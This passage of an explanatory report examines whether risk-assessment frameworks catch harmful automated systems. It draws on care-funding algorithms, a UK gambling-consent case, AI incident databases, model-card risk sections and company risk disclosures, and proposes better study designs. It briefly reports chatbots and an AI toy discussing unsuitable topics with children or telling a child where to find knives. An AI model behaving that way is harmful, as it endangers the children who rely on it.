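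In its update *a new way of planning*, the agency replies that "real people who are trained NDIS staff" will approve every plan. It also says that people will still be able to take their plan to an outside tribunal. These assurances don't contradict the leaked briefing. Staff can approve plans they have no power to change, as the nurses in Arkansas did, and a tribunal can hear a case without the power to set a new budget, as in Idaho. The main question is whether the tribunal will be able to replace the amount the program calculated.

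In this case, the people affected could at least object before the system was in use, because the government consulted them on the rules until March 2026. They said they did not understand how their assessment scores would determine their funding, and asked for clear ways to dispute decisions, according to the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New framework planning* (2026).

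### Which frameworks would have flagged these systems

None of the European or Canadian frameworks described earlier applied to these systems, but they give an idea of which ones a reviewer would have caught:

| System | EU AI Act, if used in the EU | Known checks before use |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas care hours | A listed use, but fixed rules may not count as AI | A public rule-making process whose notice did not properly describe the algorithm |
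| Idaho budgets | A listed use, though whether the formula counts as AI is arguable | Statistical work on the 733 usable records |
| nH Predict | High-risk only if the insurer acts for a public authority | None made public |
| WISeR | Probably high-risk, as a decision about a public service | Unclear, and EFF has requested any tests for accuracy and bias |
| NDIS plans | A listed use, but fixed rules may not count as AI | Public consultation and workshops |

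The EU's data protection rules on automated decisions would probably cover all five if staff relied heavily on the software's result. Canada's questionnaire would give a high score to decisions that last a year and affect someone's health, but it would not apply to a state or a private insurer. The law professor Jennifer Oliva argues that US regulators should require safety checks before insurers use such software, according to The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care*.

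A reviewer in Arkansas could easily have raised the flag "affects disabled people", since nearly everyone on the programme was disabled or frail, but that flag would not have revealed that the software ignored diabetes. The state could have found the error with a simple test before January 2016, by sending InterRAI a few hundred completed assessments, including some from people with diabetes and cerebral palsy, and comparing its results with those of the vendor's software. Fries did this for one person during a break in a trial and showed that the software's result for her was wrong.

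## Betting promotions aimed at a man with a gambling problem

The man known in the English courts as RTM was less obviously vulnerable than the people on the Arkansas programme, whom any list of vulnerable groups would have covered. He was an adult with a salary and an online betting account, but he was also a problem gambler. In 2017 and 2018, Sky Betting and Gaming profiled him and sent him targeted promotions.

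RTM sued the two firms behind the brand, Bonne Terre and Hestview, and the High Court ruled for him in January 2025. *Consent, gambling addiction, and the importance of the individual facts* (5 Essex Chambers, 2025) called the ruling the first really thorough exploration of consent in the country's data protection law. The company won on appeal in April 2026, and RTM has since taken the case to the Supreme Court.

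### How betting records became promotions

Sky Betting kept about 500 behavioural data points on each customer it tracked and updated them continuously, Computer Weekly reports. It also received data from outside companies, including 83 data points from Signal and 19,000 from Iovation.

The marketing team used this data to predict what each customer might do next. One model estimated how likely people who bet on sport outside matches were to bet during matches too, so the team could encourage the most receptive. Others predicted which bingo customers would play side games, or picked out customers with "abnormally high" activity on a product so the company could improve their offers, according to Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling*. RTM received bonuses, invitations to try new products and reminders of how much he could have won.

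The team also monitored how customers responded and used the results in later campaigns. If a compulsive gambler receives a free bet and spends the evening gambling, the system records that the offer worked, and he becomes a better prospect for the next one. As with the fitness app's streak message, this can happen without anyone at the company intending to exploit an addiction.

Refusing cookies would probably not have helped RTM much. The Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026) found no evidence that the company had used cookie data for the emails and special offers he complained about. The company built its customer profiles mainly from transactions, which a betting company has to record anyway.

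### "High value" but never high risk

Sky Betting had a system for stopping promotions to customers who seemed to be at risk, but it never stopped them for RTM. According to the High Court's findings, as quoted by Bailiwick Express, the modelling had marked him as a "high value" customer, and the financial triggers for stopping promotions were set too high for a man of his means to reach, even when he was gambling all the money he could get. *Gambling giant unlawfully bombarded suicidal gambler with ads*, by the campaign group The Christian Institute, reports that the court heard he could have gambled his entire salary without triggering a safeguard.

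A fixed trigger works worst for people with little money. Suppose a company stops promotions when someone loses £3,000 in a month. A customer who earns £10,000 a month will reach the trigger with money left for rent, but one who earns £1,800 may lose a whole month's pay, borrow more and still not reach it.

RTM said the marketing made him gamble more, and at times when he didn't want to. No court has yet decided how much of his loss it caused, because the High Court left compensation for a later hearing. This is hard to determine because heavy gamblers get more promotions, so he would have received many of them even if they had no effect on him. The promotions could still have increased his losses without causing his addiction.

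Sky Betting said that it fundamentally disagreed with the 2025 judgment and had made significant changes to its controls over the previous six years.

### Why the High Court rejected his consent

A company can send marketing emails to individuals only if they consent, with limited exceptions. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the company has to prove it.

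Sky Betting had records of several apparent agreements by RTM. In April 2017 he clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner. The company recorded that he opted in to marketing that July, and it began sending him promotions two days later. In April 2018 it asked customers to consent again. He scrolled through the new terms and the privacy notice, ticked four boxes and left his marketing preferences unchanged. He remembered none of this, and said that if he had ticked the boxes, it was to make the text go away.

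The High Court judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, considered three things:

- what RTM had actually understood and wanted
- whether he had made an autonomous choice, which could include choosing not to read the details
- whether the company had good enough evidence of his consent

On this approach, someone who skips a privacy notice because it is boring can still give valid consent, since skipping it was their own decision. Collins Rice thought the 2018 screens were good enough for the company to assume that most customers had made such a decision. But she accepted RTM's evidence that his gambling problem had compromised his decisions throughout the period. He clicked the boxes to get to a bet, so his consent came from the same craving that the promotions then fed. She said the result was possibly "a fine balance", but held that his consent was not free enough and that the marketing was unlawful.

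RTM had not argued this. He had argued that he never agreed to the marketing, or that Sky Betting had not asked properly. The appeal judges later held that deciding the case on a different basis was unfair to the company, which had not had a proper chance to respond.

Collins Rice accepted that RTM wanted the promotions and perhaps even craved them. But Lord Justice Warby, who gave the main appeal judgment, pointed out that the law normally holds adults with legal capacity to their decisions, even irrational ones. He could not tell how impaired someone's choice had to be before it stopped counting. This is a serious objection, because many customers click through privacy notices impatiently, and Collins Rice's test gave companies no clear way to tell impatience from compulsion.

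### The test on appeal

In April 2026 the Court of Appeal allowed the company's appeal on all five grounds. It held that the test for consent is objective. A company must show that the customer did something that signified agreement, such as ticking a box, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous in light of how the company asked and the general relationship between them. The company does not have to prove what was in the customer's mind, and whether a particular customer was vulnerable is irrelevant to whether they consented.

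Warby's main reason was that no company could comply with the earlier test. However well a company designed its screens, it might not be able to detect that a customer had an addiction or had a blackmailer standing behind them. He also thought the problem would extend well beyond gambling, for example to alcohol sales. The official summary, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), adds that the rules on online gambling have no bearing on whether the test of consent is objective.

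Collins Rice had accepted that some risk would always remain, but thought data protection law placed that risk on the company. There is a case for this, since the company chooses to send the promotions and profits from them. Warby acknowledged that this approach would push companies to improve their systems, which might be desirable for problem gamblers, but he considered it disproportionate as a rule for every business.

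Companies can still fail the objective test. A pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent, and Sky Betting accepted that the way it obtained consent to cookies before the 2018 changes was inadequate. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, reprimanded Bonne Terre in September 2024 for placing cookies unlawfully, according to Slaughter and May. Researchers reported that 86% of UK-licensed gambling websites were breaching the GDPR, according to Swansea University's *Nine in 10 UK gambling websites breaching data privacy law, study finds* (2026), though this is their assessment and not a court's finding.

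On 28 September 2026, the UK Supreme Court gave RTM permission for part of a further appeal. The court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) lists issues that include whether consent has subjective elements and two questions about procedure. Until the court rules otherwise, the objective test is the law.

### What a seller should know

Sky Betting and the ICO both proposed that a customer's consent might fail if the company knew, or ought to have known, about his addiction. This would have dealt with the case of the hidden blackmailer, because a company can't be expected to know about one.

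The appeal judges rejected this compromise too. They thought a company would end up having to prove either that a customer's judgement was not impaired or that the company could not have known it was. They also noted that the GDPR has a special rule for children, which requires a company relying on consent to make reasonable efforts to check that a parent has agreed. That rule would hardly be needed if companies already had to look into each customer's ability to choose.

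But Warby suggested two other ways a company's knowledge could matter. If a customer tells a company about a condition that casts real doubt on their ability to choose freely, ticking a box might no longer count as "unambiguous" consent. And using someone's data might be unfair, even with consent, if the company knew or should have known that a disability or outside pressure had compromised their ability to choose. A court could then consider whether the company had broken the gambling regulator's codes. Lewis Silkin (2026) advises companies to watch this line of argument. RTM's own claim that the company treated him unfairly is still undecided, though he has based it on the company's privacy notices.

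Sky Betting had also conceded that a gambling company can't use its own "legitimate interests" to justify marketing to a problem gambler if it has grounds to know about the problem. The High Court made no finding that Sky Betting had such grounds, so it is still an open question whether having 500 data points on a customer should count as knowing about a gambling problem.

Customers who sued another betting company, Betfair, for negligence have had little success. One of them, Lee Gibson, had had a gambling disorder since at least 2015. According to Clifford Chance (2025), the High Court held that Betfair neither knew nor ought to have known about it, because he had hidden it and supplied financial information suggesting he could afford his losses. 3VB's *Court of Appeal Judgment in “Landmark” Gambling Dispute* reports that his appeal failed in December 2025.

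In November 2026 the High Court also dismissed a claim over the death of Luke Ashton, whose widow argued that Betfair had failed to identify and respond to his gambling. *High Court gives important judgment on gambling operators’ duty of care* (Andrews, 2026) describes the ruling as important guidance on when a gambling company must take care to prevent psychiatric injury. A solicitor quoted in *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026) thinks it mainly narrows when a company can be held to have known about a disorder. The solicitor's firm, Wiggin, represented Sky Betting in RTM's case, so other lawyers may read the ruling differently.

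Rules that depend on what a company knows can discourage it from looking for problem gamblers. A company that builds a good detector will know about thousands of them and may be liable for every promotion it sends them, while a company with a poor detector can say it didn't know. The words "should have known" are meant to prevent this, but they work only if courts treat a pattern in the data as a warning that the company ought to have noticed.

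### The cost of detecting a problem

Sky Betting would have needed some idea of RTM's income to notice that he was losing more than he could afford. It could have asked for payslips, bought credit data or inferred his earnings from where he lived and how he paid. All of these would have meant more profiling, mostly of people with no gambling problem. RTM argued that his betting data already revealed an addiction with implications for his mental health, and that the company therefore needed the stronger justification that the GDPR requires for health data. If he is right, a company would also need that justification to label a customer a "probable addict", even if it did so to protect them.

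Even an accurate detector would make many mistakes, for the same reason that a watch raises false alarms about hypertension. In an invented example, a company has 100,000 customers, of whom 2,000 have a gambling disorder, and can set its detector to a low or a high threshold:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Problem gamblers flagged | 1,400 | 600 |
| Problem gamblers missed | 600 | 1,400 |
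| Other customers flagged | 4,900 | 490 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 22% | 55% |

If the company only stops sending promotions, a customer flagged by mistake misses a few free bets, and the low threshold seems clearly better. If it freezes accounts or demands bank statements, 4,900 false alarms are much harder to justify. But the company loses revenue whenever it stops marketing to a keen customer, which gives it a reason to prefer the high threshold in both cases.

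RTM's case shows that one company's system missed one man, but not how many others it missed. To measure that, researchers would need a random sample of all the company's customers, just as an agency would need a random sample of all its care decisions.

They would also need to check that the response helps. Someone who clicked through a privacy notice to place a bet may dismiss a message suggesting a break just as quickly. A deposit limit is harder to ignore, but a customer who reaches it can open an account with a competitor. A fair test would randomly assign flagged customers to a message, a limit, an end to promotions or no change, and compare their total losses across every betting company they use.

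The privacy objection is weaker for a company that already profiles its customers to sell to them. Sky Betting used models to detect unusually high activity so that it could improve its offers. It could have used the same signal to pause promotions, without collecting anything new or deciding whether the customer was ill. A sudden change in a customer's own behaviour, such as deposits tripling within a month, could trigger the pause without any information about their income. Some of those customers would just have had a pay rise, and they would miss some offers.

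### Would a list have covered him?

A list based on age would have missed RTM. A list that includes disability might have covered him, depending on the law. Britain's Equality Act 2010 defines a disability as an impairment with a substantial and long-term adverse effect on someone's ability to carry out normal daily activities. Regulations under the Act exclude addiction to alcohol, nicotine and other substances but don't mention gambling, so a person with a severe gambling disorder might qualify. The Americans with Disabilities Act explicitly excludes compulsive gambling.

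Britain's Gambling Act 2005 uses a more open category. One of its aims is to protect "children and other vulnerable persons" from harm or exploitation, which can include people like RTM. But this helps customers only if someone identifies them as vulnerable, and Sky Betting's system did not identify RTM as vulnerable.

According to the Court of Appeal, under the objective test of consent, whether there is an imbalance of power depends on the parties' status or the general characteristics of a group, not on one person's circumstances. A company may therefore have to use simpler language if many of its customers are children, but it doesn't have to treat consent differently because one adult is situationally vulnerable. This makes the law predictable, but people like RTM must rely on the less certain argument about fairness.

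Once the GDPR took effect in May 2018, profiling like this would have required a data protection impact assessment, because the company scored and monitored customers on a large scale. The requirement would have applied whether or not any of them was addicted. The assessor would then have had to ask how much a customer on an ordinary salary could lose before the promotions stopped. The EU's AI Act would not class such marketing as high-risk, and its ban on exploiting vulnerabilities would cover RTM only if his disorder counted as a disability or his finances as a specific economic situation.

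## How well the flags match recorded harms

RTM's losses are well documented because he sued and a judge examined the company's records. Few people harmed by an app or an automated decision have their cases examined in court. To judge flags across many products, researchers mostly rely on incident collections, public databases of cases where AI caused or nearly caused harm. The main ones are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Editors select the entries in the first two, while the OECD's monitor groups news reports about the same event.

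### Incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws 1,331 incidents involving children from these three sources. It includes a case if AI played a material part, at least one person affected was under 18, and the report had enough detail to classify what went wrong. It counts credible risks of harm as well as actual harm. The OECD's monitor supplied 86% of the cases, so most of the collection comes from news coverage.

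Two researchers classified the incidents independently and then settled their disagreements. They assigned each incident one main failure, whichever was closest to the harm. On a sample of 150 incidents, their initial agreement was 0.73 for types of harm and 0.67 for failures, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Firm conclusions conventionally require agreement above 0.80, so the counts of failures are provisional.

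The largest group of harms, with 475 incidents, concerned children's dignity and identity. Of these, 447 involved sexualised images of minors or sexual exploitation, which made up a third of the whole collection. Another 409 incidents involved psychological harm, including 79 cases of compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. Only 85 involved physical harm.

In 2023, pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a "nudification" app to turn photos of female classmates into fake nudes, which then spread through group chats. A reviewer who asked only whether children use the product would have missed the girls, who had never used it. This is a good reason to identify the user and the subject separately, as Golpayegani and colleagues do in their five-part description. The EU's new ban on intimate images made without consent covers such an app, and a regulator does not have to show that the victims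 belong to a vulnerable group.

Most of the failures had more to do with how people deployed or used a system than with the quality of its model. In 398 incidents, the main failure was a product breaking the expectations of its setting, as when Snap's My AI discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The main failure was malicious use in 228 incidents, broken rules or poor governance in 227, and overreliance or misleadingly humanlike design in 146. It was a technical fault in the model in 196.

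The setting can also turn a small technical fault into a serious incident. At a high school in the Baltimore area, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. A reviewer could have used the detector's accuracy to estimate how often such mistakes would happen. But the reviewer could have predicted the handcuffing only by asking what happened after an alert and whether anyone checked the image before the police arrived.

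### Why slow harm stays out of the record

Compulsive use, the harm most closely tied to behaviour-change systems, makes up about 6% of the children's incidents. That is weak evidence that such systems rarely hurt children, because gradual harm can be harder to report. A fake nude has a date, a victim and perhaps a police report, so a journalist can write about it the same day. If a teenager sleeps an hour less each night for a year to protect a streak in an app, there is no single event to report. Her parents may not notice, and she may not connect her tiredness with the app.

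Jiao and colleagues also think their own figures undercount dependence, subtle persuasion and long-term emotional problems, because these build up in private. Their sources are mostly in English, and every account comes from a journalist, litigant, regulator or company rather than a child.

Incident collections can also make a case look more certain than it is. Jiao and colleagues classify the death of Megan Garcia's son as a loss of life and list overreliance or misleadingly humanlike design as the main failure. That is a fair reading of the press reports, but no court has decided whether Character.AI contributed to his death.

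Some methods of rating harm are poorly suited to recording slow damage. AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes an automated tool that scores severity in ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and harm to democratic norms, but has no category for psychological harm. A reviewer could perhaps record a worsened eating disorder as physical harm, but would struggle to find a category for months of worry about false heart alerts.

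### Legal classes for news stories

Some collections attach the EU AI Act's risk levels to incidents. In MIT's incident tracker, a language-model pipeline run by a company called Arcola AI rated 5% of reported incidents "unacceptable", a level the Act bans, and 26% high-risk. These figures are not a direct test of the Act's flags, so they don't show that it catches 31% of harmful uses and misses 69%.

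But the Act classifies most systems by intended purpose, while news reports describe what went wrong. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* gives the example of emotion recognition at work, which is high-risk if it serves a medical or safety purpose and banned otherwise. An article about workers who object to the cameras may not mention their purpose. A story about care software may not mention whether the insurer was acting for a public authority, which can also change the class.

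The lower risk levels are even harder to classify. The usual scheme has a "limited risk" level for systems such as chatbots that must disclose that they are AI. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk* omits this level because legal scholars have argued that it is not distinct. The system that Davvetas and colleagues tested scored much lower on limited-risk scenarios (F1 of 0.65) and minimal-risk ones (0.45) than on high-risk ones.

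When language models assigned the four levels to news incidents that experts had already labelled, the most accurate of five set-ups agreed with the experts only 54% of the time. This is a reason not to treat the 26% figure as precise, although it doesn't measure the accuracy of MIT's pipeline.

The law can also change after an incident. Deepfake video generation is the most common purpose of the systems in MIT's tracker. Under the original Act, the main duty for most deepfakes was to disclose that they were artificial, but the new ban covers sexual deepfakes made without consent. A 2024 incident involving such a deepfake could therefore move from a low risk level to the highest, even though the product and the harm are the same.

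MIT's figures support the rough conclusion that much of the harm in the news comes from uses outside the Act's high-risk class. People caused about half of the incidents intentionally, and a list of sensitive purposes is poorly suited to catching someone who uses an ordinary image generator for fraud.

### What developers overlook

Developers who share AI models on Hugging Face can describe each model and its limitations in a "model card". Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined 461,181 of these cards in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. Only 14% had a section related to risk, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantive, usually because the developer had left the template's instructions in place. Roughly 2% of the cards therefore had useful information about risk, and many of those developers had copied it from another card.

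The researchers then compared the risks developers mentioned with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database:

| Category | Share of risks developers mentioned | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Technical failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

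The clearest gap is malicious use. Developers test what a model does when it works and when it fails, but a deepfake scam relies on a model that works well. Someone who writes that a model "outputs realistic faces" has named the capability such a scam relies on, but not the people it might hurt.

Overreliance matters most for companion chatbots and AI coaches, but it is rare in both columns. Academic researchers gave it more attention, and it made up 7% of the risks they identified. They may be exaggerating it or have noticed a problem that seldom makes the news. Rao and colleagues favour the second explanation for broad social harms, which take longer to appear and are harder to trace. We would expect few recorded incidents in either case, so the incident data can't show which explanation is right.

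The table compares shares, so developers who write a lot about bias will seem to neglect other risks. It also compares categories rather than individual models, so a warning about fraud in one model's card and a fraud committed with another model both add to the totals, even though the warning didn't predict that fraud. The developer of a general model can hardly know that a toymaker will put it inside a talking bear, and the toymaker, who does know, wouldn't assess that use in a model card.

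### How organisations assess their own systems

*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), draws on 38 interviews with developers, organisations that use AI, and experts in five EU countries. The interviews covered AI uses in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits, including deciding who is eligible for a disability pension and assessing a child's reading ability.

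None of the developers or user organisations assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, much as the GDPR and Canadian assessments described earlier tend to focus on data. No organisation in education mentioned the right to education, and none in public benefits mentioned the right to social security. One supplier said too few customers had asked about fundamental rights to justify writing internal guidelines. Another organisation had measured gender and age bias in its recruitment or staffing software but introduced no new policies or procedures as a result.

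People also disagreed about whether their systems were high-risk, sometimes about the same system. If two colleagues would classify one product differently, whether it gets flagged depends partly on who assesses it. FRA warns that organisations could misclassify systems when they decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk* raises the possibility of deliberate "risk hacking", in which a company chooses a way of measuring risk that puts its product in a lower class. FRA's interviews mostly point to confusion, but a company that deliberately misclassified its product would be unlikely to tell an EU agency.

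The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before the relevant duties applied and before the Commission published its draft guidance on classification, so practice may have improved since. The sample is too small to estimate how many organisations do better. Still, the interviews suggest that many assessments would miss the harm to someone who loses a benefit, even when the system is correctly flagged.

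### Warnings made before the harm

Testing whether flags predict harm requires comparing an assessment made beforehand with what happened later. Of these studies, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to doing this. Companies listed on American stock markets must disclose risks that could matter to investors in dated filings. The researchers matched 1,901 AI incidents to filings from before and after the incidents, using 24 types of risk.

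In 45% of the incidents, a company involved had already disclosed that type of risk. In 5% it disclosed the risk only afterwards, and in 50% it did not disclose it at all. Companies had disclosed the risk beforehand for 62% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 1% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Tesla disclosed the risk that drivers would misuse its driver-assistance features, but Alphabet, Meta and Snap mostly did not disclose similar risks from their chatbots.

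Even the 45% is a generous estimate, because almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI. When the researchers counted a warning about any AI harm as a match for any incident, the share of incidents with no matching disclosure before or after they happened fell from 50% to 26%, although the companies' disclosures had not changed. An assessment framework can improve its apparent record in the same way by flagging everything that "may affect vulnerable people".

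Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on a similar pattern in cybersecurity. Companies' warnings about cybersecurity risk were associated with later breaches until the American regulator issued guidance in 2011. Companies then began to disclose the risk whether or not they were particularly exposed, and the association weakened.

These filings are written for investors, so a company can leave out a serious harm to users if it is unlikely to affect the share price. They also exclude private companies, one of which, OpenAI, is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. The researchers started from incidents and looked for warnings, so they could count harms that nobody had warned of but not warnings that no harm followed. None of the studies described here compares a product's pre-release assessment with the harm the product later caused.

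### One set of records, three hit rates

Suppose an incident collection covers 100 harmful products, 40 of which a framework had flagged. The framework seems to have caught 40% of harmful products. But the collection includes only products whose harm someone reported, and the chance of a report may differ between flagged and unflagged products. The invented figures below all produce the same 100 records:

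| | Equal reporting | Flagged products reported more | Unflagged products reported more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful flagged products that get into the records | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Harmful unflagged products that get into the records | 50% | 10% | 80% |
| Actual number of harmful flagged products | 80 | 50 | 400 |
| Actual number of harmful unflagged products | 120 | 600 | 75 |
| Share of harmful products that were flagged | 40% | 8% | 84% |
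| Share of flags that were false alarms, if 500 products were flagged | 84% | 90% | 20% |

The same records fit either a framework that catches almost nothing or one that catches most harmful products. Filling in the last row also requires the total number of flagged products, which an incident collection doesn't contain because people don't file reports about products that work.

The middle scenario seems the most realistic for wearables because wellness products have lighter reporting duties. The AI Act will create a similar imbalance. It requires makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, though not to the public, but doesn't require this of makers of ordinary fitness apps.

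The last scenario could apply when a collection includes both care algorithms and chatbots, because a toy that tells a child where to find knives is more newsworthy than a cut in one man's care hours.

Flags that work distort the count too, because the harm they prevent never enters the records.

What the incident figures mean depends on how many AI systems are high-risk. FRA cites a 2023 review by the Munich-based Applied AI of more than 100 systems used by businesses, which judged 18% to be high-risk under the draft Act and 40% to be unclear. If 18% of all AI systems are high-risk and each incident involves a different system, MIT's 26% would make a high-risk system about 1.6 times as likely as any other to appear in the tracker. If all the unclear systems are high-risk too, the share rises to 58%, and a high-risk system would be only about a quarter as likely as any other to appear. Business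 software is a poor stand-in for all AI, so neither result is a finding, but the conclusion can reverse depending on how the unclear systems are classified.

The number of users matters just as much. A chatbot with 100 million users and 50 incidents has one incident for every two million users. A toy with 10,000 users and five incidents has one for every 2,000, a rate a thousand times higher, yet the chatbot would look ten times worse in a ranking by number of incidents.

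### What the counts can support

One well-documented case of harm from an unflagged product is enough to show that a flag missed something, even if the total number of products is unknown. The incident collections contain many candidates, and some of the same gaps recur: tools that strangers use against children, ordinary products in unsuitable settings, and chatbots that people come to rely on. The collections are therefore useful for deciding which questions to add to a framework, but not for estimating what proportion of harmful products it misses.

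There is much less evidence on false alarms. Finding it would require following flagged products that appear in no incident report and checking whether they were harmless, had been fixed effectively, or had gone unobserved. The incident data cannot show whether critics are right that risk assessments burden too many harmless products.

### A study that would measure both

A better study would start with products instead of incidents. Suppose 10,000 new products that could affect children, patients, or older or disabled people are due for release in one year, and a framework flags 1,000 of them. Researchers would choose 500 flagged and 500 unflagged products at random. Before release, at least two independent assessors would classify each product without seeing each other's answers, and the researchers would store the results with a copy of the version assessed.

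For the next two years, they would use the same method to measure harm from every product. They would need each maker to tell them how many users it has, and would contact a random sample of those users instead of waiting for complaints. The harms they measured would depend on the product, for example eating-disorder symptoms for a calorie counter, unnecessary hospital visits for a heart monitor, and wrongly refused hours of care for a care program. They would compare users with similar people who don't use the product, because some users would have become ill anyway.

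If 100 of the 500 flagged products turned out to be harmful, along with 10 of the 500 unflagged ones, scaling up to all 10,000 products would give 200 hits, 800 false alarms and 180 misses. The framework would have caught 53% of the harmful products. Only 2% of unflagged products would be harmful, but the unflagged group is so large that it would contain nearly half of all harmful products. The estimate of misses is based on just ten harmful products, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to 330, and the researchers would benefit from checking more unflagged products.

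This still wouldn't measure the harm that flags prevent. To estimate that, a regulator could choose by lot which products close to the threshold get a full review before release. If the reviewed products later did less harm than the others, the difference would estimate how much harm the review prevented. Products that already looked dangerous would have to stay out of the lottery, since it would be wrong to skip their review for an experiment.

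A cheaper version may become possible in the EU once the high-risk duties apply. The public database will then list many high-risk systems alongside systems whose makers claimed an exemption, and researchers could follow a random sample of each. That would test whether makers use the exemption properly, but it would leave out most companion chatbots, calorie counters and sleep trackers, which nobody has to register.
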